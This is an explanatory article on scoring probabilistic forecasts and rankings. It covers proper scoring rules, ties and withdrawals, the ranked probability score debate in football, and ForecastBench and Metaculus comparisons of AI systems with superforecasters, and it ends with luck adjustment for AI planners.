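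The score also depends on which pairs are compared. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small language model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a given benchmark. The model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, but they kept only pairs whose results were roughly one, two or three standard deviations apart. This removes near ties, where luck may decide the winner, but it also selects pairs by their outcomes.

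Suppose the measured gap between two ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The better idea scores higher 69% of the time, but this rises to 80% if the evaluator drops every pair with a gap smaller than 0.8 in either direction. A model can therefore look more accurate on the remaining pairs than it would be on the ideas a research system has to choose between.

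### Asking for the order that the score rewards

Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if there is a scoring rule under which only the truthful answer has the best expected score. Right-or-wrong marking elicits the most likely order, and Kendall's distance elicits the order with the lowest expected distance, as long as only one order qualifies in each case. In the example, the most likely order is ABC and the order with the lowest expected distance is BCA, so the evaluator has to tell forecasters which kind of order to report.

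Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, gives a similar example in which an item has label 1 and one other label. The other label is 2 with a probability of 28%, and 3, 4 or 5 with a probability of 24% each. The most likely answer is "1 and 2". But its expected F1 score, a common measure of overlap between two sets where higher is better, is 0.64, while "1" alone has 0.67. Resin therefore questions judging the same answers by both accuracy and F1.

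An evaluator can also ask for a ranking that has little to do with the outcome. *HindSight* (2026) compared a language model's ratings of AI-generated research ideas with how well the ideas matched research that appeared later. Ideas the model rated as more novel tended to match worse (rank correlation −0.29), and ideas it rated as more feasible tended to match better (correlation 0.25). Someone who wants to know which ideas will succeed should ask the model to rank them by how likely they are to succeed.

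Ties cause a different problem. If A and B finish level ahead of C, both ABC and BAC are correct, and a forecaster who must name one order can't report the tie. Werner (2022), in *Elicitability of Instance and Object Ranking*, shows that standard scores then have several best answers, so they don't elicit a single truthful one. Werner remedies this by treating each ranking with ties as a separate answer, which raises the number of possible answers from 6 to 13 for three items, and from about 3.6 million to about 102 million for ten.

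Giving half credit for ties rewards forecasters for predicting ties they don't expect. Suppose A has a 45% chance of beating B, B has a 40% chance of beating A, and there is a 15% chance of a tie. The penalty is one point for naming the wrong winner and half a point if only the forecast or only the outcome is a tie. The average penalty is then 0.475 points for naming A but 0.425 for predicting a tie, even though a tie is the least likely result.

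### Listing only the likeliest answers

Ten items can be ranked in 3.6 million orders, and nobody can give each one a considered probability. Resin proposes probabilistic top lists, in which the forecaster gives only the few most likely answers and their probabilities. The evaluator spreads the remaining probability evenly over the unlisted answers and applies an ordinary proper score. The answers can be whole orders or just the possible winners.

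Suppose ten companies are raising money, and a forecaster gives A a 50% chance and B a 20% chance of raising the most. The other eight companies get 3.75% each. On the 0-to-2 Brier scale, the forecast scores 0.30 if A wins, 0.90 if B wins and 1.23 if any other company wins. If the probabilities for A and B are right, the expected score is 0.70, no matter how the remaining 30% is really divided among the other eight.

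Resin proves that the best list of a given length contains the most likely answers with their true probabilities. Extending a truthful list never worsens its expected score, so evaluators can fairly compare lists of different lengths. In this example, listing only A at 50% has an expected score of 0.72, compared with 1 for listing it at 100%.

The method needs a safeguard because forecasters could exploit the even spread. Suppose four answers have true probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. If a forecaster lists only the 50% and 10% answers, the evaluator splits the remaining 40% evenly and gives the other two their correct 20% each. This list then scores better than an honest list of the top two. Resin prevents this by dropping listed answers that have less probability than the unlisted ones and adding a penalty.

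### A probability for every order

The Plackett–Luce model gives every order a probability using one number per item, called its worth. *Modelling time-varying rankings with autoregressive and score-driven dynamics* (Holý and Zouhar, 2022) describes the model as building a ranking from the top down. At each stage, an item's chance of coming next is its worth divided by the total worth of the items still available. If A, B and C have worths of 5, 3 and 2, A comes first with probability 5/10 and B then comes second with probability 3/5, so the order ABC has probability 0.30.

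| Order | Probability | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 30.0% | 1.20 |
| BAC | 21.4% | 1.54 |
| ACB | 20.0% | 1.61 |
| CAB | 12.5% | 2.08 |
| BCA | 8.6% | 2.46 |
| CBA | 7.5% | 2.59 |

The log score suits this model because it needs only the probability of the order that happened. The score can also be split by stage. The score of 1.20 for ABC is 0.69 for A coming first plus 0.51 for B coming second, so the evaluator can see which stage added most to the penalty. If the results cover only the top few places, the evaluator can add up the scores for just those stages.

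Worths can't represent every belief. For example, no set of worths gives ABC a 40% chance and BCA and CBA 30% each. The closest fit has worths of about 20, 52 and 28, which give ABC only 13%. If the 40/30/30 probabilities are right, this fit has an expected log score of 1.65, compared with 1.09 for the probabilities themselves. An evaluator who accepts only worths may therefore penalize forecasters for the limits of the format as well as for their own errors. Worths estimated from a short record can also be far too extreme. As Holý and Zouhar point out, an item that has always come first gets an infinite worth, so the log score would be infinite the first time it lost.

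*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) also studies the Mallows model, which starts from a central order and makes other orders less likely the further they are from it in Kendall's distance. The log score is a multiple of the distance between the central order and the actual one, plus a constant. If all forecasters must use the same spread around the central order, the log score ranks them exactly as Kendall's distance does. If they choose their own spread, the log score also rewards them for knowing how uncertain the order is.

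### Scoring the pairs

An evaluator can also treat each pair as a yes-or-no question and average the Brier scores. If A, B and C have worths of 5, 3 and 2, the forecasts are 62.5% for A over B, 71.4% for A over C and 60% for B over C. This score is proper for the pairwise probabilities, but it can't distinguish between different distributions over full orders that have the same pairwise probabilities.

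Thies and colleagues give an example in which all six orders of A, B and C are equally likely. A model gives ABC and CBA a one-in-three chance each and the other four orders one in twelve each. Every item still has an even chance of beating every other, so the model scores 0.25 on each pair, the same as the right forecast. But it gives B only a one-in-six chance of coming first, when the true chance is one in three. The log score for full orders penalizes this error, with an expected score of 2.02 for the model and 1.79 for the right forecast.

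Calibration on smaller groups of items, which Thies and colleagues call sub-rankings, has the same limitation. They prove that a model calibrated for full rankings is also calibrated for sub-rankings and for the top places, but neither implies calibration for full rankings. A model can also be calibrated on every pair but not on which item comes first, or the other way round.

The researchers saw this difference in tests on two real datasets, "movies" and "political". A method that learned each pair separately was the best calibrated on pairs. But when they converted its pairwise probabilities into Plackett–Luce worths, the probabilities they got for full orders were poorly calibrated.

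They also tested reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. Each reward model's scores implied a probability that a given answer was the best of four. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

For long rankings, each full order occurs too rarely to check its calibration. Thies and colleagues suggest focusing on the rankings of greatest interest, or on sub-rankings and top places. For example, a laboratory that can test only three ideas should score forecasts of which ideas will finish in the top three.

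### Ordered categories and the football dispute

The ranked probability score is designed for categories with a natural order, such as missing, reaching or doubling a funding target. For r categories it is

RPS = [(P₁ − O₁)² + … + (Pᵣ₋₁ − Oᵣ₋₁)²] / (r − 1).

Here Pᵢ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be in one of the first i categories, and Oᵢ is 1 if the outcome is in one of them and 0 otherwise. The score is an average of Brier scores, one for each cutoff between categories. It is strictly proper, and lower is better. With two categories there is only one cutoff, so the score equals the Brier score, as *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) notes.

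Researchers disagree about whether football forecasts need this score. Constantinou and Fenton, in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, argue that the forecasts do need it, because a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. They compare pairs of forecasts for five imaginary matches. The table shows two of those pairs, both for matches that end in a home win.

| Home, draw, away | RPS | Brier score (0 to 2) | Log score |
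|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.085 | 0.260 | 0.51 |
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 0.125 | 0.260 | 0.51 |
| 50%, 45%, 5% | 0.126 | 0.455 | 0.69 |
| 55%, 10%, 35% | 0.163 | 0.335 | 0.60 |

Constantinou and Fenton prefer the first forecast to the second and the third to the fourth, because the preferred forecasts put less probability on an away win. Of the scores they compare, only the ranked probability score ranks the forecasts as they do for all five matches.

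Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that one result can't show which forecast is better. In another of the five matches, Constantinou and Fenton prefer a forecast of 100% for the winning home team to one of 90%, although 90% could have been the true probability. Wheatcroft also objects that the ranked probability score can favour a forecast that gave the actual result a lower probability, as it does in the last two rows of the table. MacKay makes a related complaint about the Brier score. In an example with six forecasters, one who gave the actual result 50% beats another who gave it 55%, because of how they divided the remaining probability among the other results.

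Since all these scores are proper, Wheatcroft asks which one identifies a perfect forecaster soonest when compared with an imperfect rival. In a simulation based on bookmakers' odds for 39,343 matches, the log score generally did best. The Brier score came second, ahead of the ranked probability score, when the rival's forecasts were close to perfect, but there was generally no significant difference between those two when the forecasts were further off.

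The first two forecasts in the table show how the ranked probability score can lose evidence. If the first is right, confirming it by the same standard as before takes about 71 matches with any of the three scores. If the second is right, it still takes about 71 with the Brier and log scores, but about 165 with the ranked probability score. Both forecasts give a home win the same probability, so the ranked probability score compares them only on whether the away team wins, and that is harder to predict when the true chance is 30% than when it is 10%.

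These results favour the log score for finding the forecaster with the right probabilities, but they don't show which of two imperfect forecasters is more useful. Wheatcroft largely leaves that question open. If a near miss harms the user less than a distant one, there is a good case for the ranked probability score. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) cites both sides and reports both scores, which is a sensible default.

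*Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions* (Ekstrøm, Ley and colleagues, 2019) extends the ranked probability score to whole rankings. The forecaster gives each team's chance of finishing in each place, and the evaluator averages the scores over teams. In one example with four teams, a forecaster gives each team a 75% chance of its expected place and a 25% chance of swapping with its neighbour. If both pairs swap, this forecast scores 0.188 (lower is better), while a forecast that gives every team an equal chance of every place scores 0.208. A log score on each team's place would rate the two forecasts equally, because both gave each team a 25% chance of the place it took. The evaluator can also give the top places more weight, provided the weights are fixed beforehand.

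The tournament score has a flaw too, because it can't distinguish some forecasts that differ. One forecast might give the orders ABC, BCA and CAB a one-in-three chance each, while another gives all six possible orders an equal chance. Both give each item a one-in-three chance of each place, so they get the same score, although A's chance of beating B is two-thirds in the first and one-half in the second.

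### When an item withdraws

Suppose A goes bankrupt after the forecasts are in. The evaluator can still score the order of B and C if the rules provided for this in advance. The order is then a conditional question, and forecasters do best by reporting honestly. If A, B and C have worths of 5, 3 and 2, the Plackett–Luce model gives B a 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, chance of finishing ahead of C. The log score is 0.51 if B finishes ahead and 0.92 if C does.

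The rule must specify how to remove A. Deleting A from every order gives B a 60% chance of finishing ahead of C, but treating A as having come last leaves only BCA and CBA, which gives B a 53% chance. For the forecast that gave ABC 40% and BCA and CBA 30% each, the two methods give B 70% and 50%. An evaluator who chose the method after seeing the result could favour one forecaster over another.

Plackett–Luce also assumes that A's departure doesn't change the odds between B and C. If A and B sell similar products, A's customers may turn to B, and B's chance of beating C should rise above 60%. When a withdrawal is likely enough to matter, the evaluator can ask beforehand for a separate forecast of how the others would rank without A.

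Deleting A, like adding an "if no war" clause, gives forecasters no credit for foreseeing its withdrawal. Suppose A has a 20% chance of going bankrupt and otherwise has a 62.5% chance of beating B. If bankruptcy counts as losing, A has a 50% chance of beating B. A forecaster who saw the risk says 50% and has an expected Brier score of 0.250, while one who missed it says 62.5% and has a worse expected score of 0.266. If forecasters know that a bankrupt company will be deleted, both should say 62.5%, and only a separate question about the withdrawal can reward the one who saw the risk.

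Some withdrawals are failures. A founder may cancel a fundraising campaign because it is going badly, and a researcher may abandon an idea because it doesn't work. Mule and colleagues took their pairs from published leaderboards, so their accuracy figures don't measure how well a model identifies ideas that fail before anyone publishes a result. If a ranking is meant to help avoid bad projects, the evaluator should rank such withdrawals last.

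A shock can also stop the whole contest. When COVID-19 ended several football seasons early in 2020, the Dutch league named no champion, while the French league ranked teams by points per game. *The Probabilistic Final Standing Calculator* (Van Eetvelde, Hvattum and Ley, 2021) instead simulated the remaining French matches 100,000 times. Lyon was officially seventh, but its most likely final place in the simulations was fifth, and it finished in the top five in about 43% of them.

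Suppose a forecaster had given Lyon a 60% chance of a top-five finish. The Brier score is 0.36 against the official table, but the squared error is only 0.03 against the simulated probability. The simulation is a proxy for the missing result, so it may favour forecasters who use a similar model. Completed seasons give it some support. Van Eetvelde and colleagues artificially stopped 15 of them and found that after 25 rounds, their model predicted the remaining matches about as well as two more elaborate models in all but one season. The French season stopped later than that, when every team had played at least 27 matches. An evaluator could reasonably use either the official table or the simulation, but should choose before the season starts.

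## How do AI forecasters compare with people once luck is allowed for?

The superforecasters on ForecastBench's leaderboard made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems that now rank beside them answered different questions in 2026. If a shock had made one period much harder to forecast, plain Brier scores would favour whichever side had the easier period.

Suppose Forecaster C scores 0.20 in a month when a shock upsets many events, while other forecasters average 0.25 on the same questions. Forecaster D scores 0.08 in a calm month when the others average 0.10. D's raw score is far better, but C looks like the better forecaster because C beat the others by 0.05 and D beat them by only 0.02.

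Subtraction makes sense because everyone who answers a question faces the same unavoidable p(1 − p), which cancels and leaves only the difference between the squared errors. To prefer C to D, the evaluator still has to assume that the others were equally good in both months and that the shock made forecasting harder for everyone by the same amount.

### Skill scores and peer scores

The traditional Brier skill score divides by a reference score instead of subtracting it:

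skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference Brier score).

When the reference is the others' average, C and D both get 20% and tie. Dividing by the reference score leaves the unavoidable randomness in the comparison, so the same lead counts for less in a hard month. A lead of 0.02 is 20% of a reference score of 0.10 but only 8% of a reference score of 0.25.

Dividing a forecaster's score by a reference score can also reward exaggeration. Suppose the evaluator does this for each question, and the reference forecast is 0.8. The reference's squared error is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so dividing by it multiplies the forecaster's squared error by 25 in the first case and about 1.6 in the second. A forecaster who also believes the probability is 0.8 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.985. The distortion is much smaller when the evaluator divides one long-run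 average by another. Even so, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) follows Wheatcroft's advice to use differences, because the ratio is biased and unreliable in small samples. Subtracting the reference score keeps honest reporting the best strategy, since the forecaster can't change the reference.

Metaculus uses subtraction in its peer score, which is based on the log score:

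peer score = 100 × (ln of own probability − average ln of the others' probabilities).

The peer score uses the probability each forecaster gave to what happened, and higher scores are better. If a shock occurs, a forecaster who gave it 10% when everyone else gave it 5% gets 69 points, even though 10% scores poorly on the ordinary log score. The peer scores on each question add up to zero, so they measure skill relative to a particular group of forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), Metaculus's report on a contest between people and AI systems, puts the average peer score of the site's combined community forecast at 14.8, but warns that the same number means something different in a tournament of bots.

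### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench asks 500 questions per round and adjusts the scores in two ways, as Bastani and colleagues explain. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On these, the benchmark takes each forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Dominus reports that the superforecasters had 57 settled market questions by August 2026, with a Brier score of 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173. The benchmark then adds the same constant to everyone's result so that it looks like an ordinary Brier score.

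Software generates the other half from data series such as share prices and temperature records. These have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how all the forecasters did, with a statistical model in which

score = forecaster's general level + question's difficulty + remainder.

The model can compare forecasters who share no questions, provided other forecasters link them. Here is a made-up example.

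| | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | – |
| Older AI model | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Newer AI model | – | 0.15 |

The older model was 0.04 worse than the superforecasters, and the newer model was 0.05 better than the older one. This puts the newer model 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters, although its raw score is worse.

The result depends on the older model's ability staying the same. If outdated knowledge makes it score 0.02 worse, the newer model is really 0.01 behind. ForecastBench limits this problem by leaving models out of its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Each link also adds its own luck. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the two could be compared on dataset questions only through intermediate models.

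The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested the difficulty adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. According to Dominus, adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true ability, compared with 0.81 for peer scores, 0.78 for a version of the Brier skill score, and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. When forecasters answer different questions, adjusting for difficulty is clearly better than ignoring it, at least if real forecasters behave roughly like the simulated ones.

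### When a shock hurts some forecasters more

Subtracting a question's difficulty removes only the effect that a shock has on everyone's scores. Suppose most forecasters ignore the risk of war, as A does in the summit example, and the evaluator uses their average score as the reference. B, who allows for war, scores 0.007 worse than they do in a peaceful year and 0.137 better in a year with a war. Two forecasters who both forecast exactly as B does will therefore have adjusted scores that differ by 0.144 if one competes only in the peaceful year and the other only in the war year.

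A single difficulty figure per question can't fix this, because the same question is harder for some forecasters than for others. The evaluator needs forecasters who answered questions in both kinds of year, or at least separate adjusted scores for the questions the shock affected.

A milder version of the problem appears in ForecastBench's data. Dominus finds that when the market's score on a question is worse by 0.10, the average forecaster's score is worse by only about 0.067. Subtracting the market's full score therefore makes the average forecaster look better on hard questions. The forecaster's score worsens less partly because a forecast of 70% is penalized much less than a market forecast of 95% when the event doesn't happen, whatever information each was based on.

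Dominus also grouped the questions by how close the price was to 50%, which the evaluator can see without knowing the outcome. Relative to the market, the average forecaster did 0.035 better on questions with prices nearest 50% than on those with prices furthest from it, a gap twice the size of the superforecasters' lead over the market. For the 90 entries that Dominus couldn't show to be worse than the market, the gap was only 0.013. The superforecasters happened to get a mix of questions on which these effects nearly cancelled, so correcting for the mix changes their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

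### The Brier Index

Since March 2026 ForecastBench has published its results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the scale in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few readers know what a Brier score of 0.086 means. There it becomes 70.6%, which is what someone would score by always giving a probability of 70.6% to events that happen and 29.4% to events that don't. It is not the percentage of questions the forecaster got right.

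Kučinskas and colleagues at first wrote that the index was strictly proper because the Brier score is. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out the mistake, and the post now includes a correction. A score stays proper when it is multiplied by a constant or a constant is added, but taking a square root can change which report has the best expected value. On a single question, the index is the same as the naive linear score (1 minus the distance between forecast and outcome), which rewards exaggeration.

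The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows, because the average Brier score becomes less random. With ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best report is already very close to 70%. ForecastBench takes the square root after averaging hundreds of scores, so the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the adjusted Brier score. If it took the square root of each question's score before averaging, the order could change.

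The square root causes more trouble for readers who compare results over time. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traced the fall to a 37% rise in the constant that ForecastBench adds back, which is the average difficulty of all its market questions.

Percentage comparisons have the same flaw, because they change with the constant used to convert the index back to Brier scores, while the gap between two scores does not. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* calculated Brier scores of 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's constant, the same gap of 0.020 would have meant an error about 33% larger.

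### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

The first prominent claims that AI had matched human forecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose results on ForecastBench were "statistically indistinguishable" from those of superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, gives the scores as 0.108 for the system and 0.111 for the superforecasters over two past rounds. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test against market prices, but it had only 64 questions, which they said was too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

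The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* strengthened the case in July 2026. It covers forecasts made before the outcomes were known. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters.

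| Developer | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two sides were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. None of these results rules out equal accuracy, but a small or noisy sample would give high p-values even if one side were better.

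On market questions, Dominus gives Cassi's system an adjusted score of −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The superforecasters score −0.0173, with an interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for Cassi's lead of 0.005 runs from about 0.020 behind to 0.029 ahead. The data are therefore consistent with no difference, but also with a superforecaster lead of 0.020. That was the overall gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 in October 2025, when Bastani and colleagues considered the superforecasters clearly ahead.

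The institute says the results are "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". It adds that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and that the rankings may shift as more questions settle. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. The new round would need about 330 settled market questions to detect a gap of 0.01 with the usual 80% power, even if the AI system's score were known exactly.

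### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the finding eight days later in *Not So Fast*. Its first objection is that the institute is comparing improving AI systems with people who forecast once, two years ago. This is a serious weakness if superforecasters have improved since then, and some probably have, because they can use AI too. In an experiment with 991 people, cited in the Metaculus review, help from a version of GPT-4 improved accuracy by 24% to 28%.

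Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, with many questions, little time and few chances to update their forecasts. By its account, about eight people forecast each question, while its clients usually get at least 16, working in teams. A reader of Bastani and colleagues' earlier results made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. That complaint is weaker now because Cassi's system also combines several forecasts. Good Judgment's complaint matters more if the question is whether an organisation should replace a team of superforecasters with an AI system, because the benchmark tested something closer to a quick poll of them.

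Good Judgment argued in April that the dataset questions favour AI, because developers now know which data series the benchmark uses and can prepare for them. In July it replied that many market questions aren't much different. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

Early rankings have also misled people. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, three of them had dropped below the superforecasters as more questions settled. But by July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, which is much harder to attribute to a lucky month.

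Good Judgment's own evidence for human superiority is weaker. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system, relying heavily on market prices, forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut came. But if the true chance was 95% and the market said 92%, the market's forecast was closer to the true chance, even though a forecast of 100% would score better 19 times in 20. The Federal Reserve holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so it would take a long time to tell whether the superforecasters or the market were more accurate.

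### Does anyone beat the market price?

Good Judgment's remaining objection is that nobody has shown whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly repeat market prices. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the prompts for market questions include a price from ten days before the forecasts are due. GPT-4.5 copied those prices almost exactly. The superforecasters also saw them, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

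Dominus therefore calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price unchanged. The table shows Brier Index scores on market questions in August 2026. Higher scores are better.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the newer price on the due date | 72.3 |
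| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Including the price in the prompt raised the scores of ForecastBench's own models by about 16 points, but they would have scored even higher by copying it. An evaluator who saw only the score of 68.1 might mistake the gain from the prompt for forecasting skill.

Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. After correcting for the number of tests, it found that 442 were worse than the market and none was demonstrably better. Dominus says it compared entries with the market price the forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses the newer price from the due date, whose Brier score was better by 0.0076. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the older price in their prompts. But most of them probably didn't, since 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than an entry that copied the older price.

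The correction is necessary because a few of 527 entries will beat the market by luck. An entry passes only if its p-value is below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. Cassi's was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017. Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand.

That argument works for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start as its human standard, but it is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had come top on market questions. Dominus's test used most of the same results. If all 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market were exactly as good as the market, and their results were independent, at least one would have about a 30% chance of getting a p-value of 0.004 or lower.

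Dominus acknowledges that the institute had already disclosed all the effects at issue. Its original paper reported that access to the crowd forecast helped the top models. A later document explained the adjustment and the simulation, and the July announcement included the caveats about overlapping intervals. Dominus objects to how other people repeat the result.

### Information that the price lacks

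Subtracting the market price from everyone's score shows who beat the market. It doesn't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions because, as Vaticinus Research points out, it takes the same amount off each score. Among AI models that add nothing to the market price, the one that copies it best can therefore still come first.

Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems itself, used a different measure of what a forecast adds. It first predicted the outcomes from the market price alone, then from the price and the forecast together, and recorded how much the log score improved. A forecast that exactly copies the price adds nothing, but a forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still add something by knowing things that traders don't. An extra variable always seems to help a little in a small sample, so Vaticinus subtracted an estimate of that effect.

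Across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, adding the forecasts of ForecastBench's own models to the price improved the log score by about 0.001, which means the probability given to what actually happened typically rose by 0.1%. The newer models added no more than the older ones. Adding the superforecasters' forecasts improved the score by about 0.09, or 9%, and the improvement was nearly the same when Vaticinus compared both groups on the same questions.

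The human figure comes from a single round with 56 market questions, so a few outcomes could have moved it a lot. The AI figure is far more precise, but it mostly describes models without specialised forecasting software. Outside entries that could search for information did somewhat better, though Vaticinus calls that result fragile. This finding is compatible with parity for Cassi's system, because a system built around several models may still find useful evidence by searching, even if each model knows very little that the market doesn't.

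### Professionals against bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids most of these difficulties by giving people and AI systems the same questions at about the same time. A team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their records on the site, competes with a team of the ten best bots. The score for a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability),

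where each probability is again the one given to what happened. Zero means a draw, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported the latest contest on December 1.

| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
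| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The last interval is calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. The pooled average for the two contests of 2026 is −1.0, with an interval from about −4.1 to 2.1. The professionals may still be slightly ahead, but a gap as large as those of 2024 and 2025 is now very unlikely. Good Judgment wrote in July that Metaculus's professionals led "by a large margin", which was true of the contests Metaculus had reported by then.

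The design removes several sources of luck and unfairness. In the spring contest, Metaculus picked the ten bots by their scores on 198 questions, then compared them with the professionals on 99 different questions that both groups answered. Picking the bots by their scores on those 99 would have counted their good luck there as skill. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with each other, so they had some of the teamwork that Good Judgment found missing from ForecastBench.

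The intervals still treat the questions as independent, but all the questions in a contest resolve within a few months of each other, so one unexpected event could affect several of them. Two separate contests in 2026 produced nearly the same result, which is reassuring, but two periods are a very small sample.

Individual rankings are less reliable than the team result. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, in August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of them. The spring Cup had 1,130 human entrants. In a field that large, luck decides much of the order near the top, but it would be surprising if luck alone gave AI systems, a small minority of entrants, half of the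 top ten places.

### Errors that people and AI share

All these comparisons are relative, so they can't detect a mistake that both sides make. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from the summer of 2026. Leading human and AI forecasters put only a 5% chance on AI solving a Millennium Problem that year, one of a set of famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes. AI did solve one. Two equal forecasts tie on a head-to-head score, and subtracting the others' average removes the shared error. Evaluators also have to look at the unadjusted scores to see that everybody did badly.

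AI systems may also fall short of people on conditional questions, even if they match them on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Experts Alexander consulted thought AI had improved since then but still trailed the best superforecasters.

The institute is now developing a test based on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay the same saved game many times and count how often each outcome follows, which gives a close estimate of its true probability. They can also change one thing in the saved game and see what difference it makes. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting real politics, but the score would depend far less on which outcome happened.

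## How can luck be removed from an AI planner's results?

An AI planner that routes ships, runs a warehouse or trades shares affects the outcome it is scored on, whereas a forecaster who gives a summit an 86.5% chance doesn't change that chance. The planner's result depends on both its decisions and chance events, so judging it by the result alone risks the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey measured. Luck is easiest to remove in a simulator or a card game, where the evaluator knows the probability of every event.

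### Subtracting the luck of the weather

Suppose an AI planner sends a cargo by sea. A storm has a 20% chance, and the evaluator estimates that one costs about 40. The planner meets the storm and ends at −20. Before anyone knew the weather, the expected cost of a storm was 0.2 × 40, or 8. The luck term is the weather's actual effect minus its expected effect:

−40 − (−8) = −32.

Subtracting this from the result gives −20 − (−32), or +12.

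Good weather is luck too. Suppose the planner would have ended at +20 without a storm. The weather then costs nothing instead of the expected 8, so the luck term is +8 and the adjusted result is again +12. On average the luck term is

0.2 × (−32) + 0.8 × 8 = 0.

Subtracting it therefore leaves the planner's average result unchanged, at 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 20 = 12. The raw results have a standard deviation of 16 per voyage, but the adjusted result is 12 in both kinds of weather, so one voyage is enough to find the average.

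Statisticians call such a term a control variate. Its average is known, and subtracting it from a noisy result removes part of the noise. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the general rule. If the control variate has a correlation of ρ with the result, subtracting the best multiple of it leaves 1 − ρ² of the variance. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%, so the evaluator needs about a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

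The expected cost of 8 stays in the score whether or not a storm comes, because the planner chose a route with a 20% risk of storms. On a route with a 5% risk, the expected cost would be only 2.

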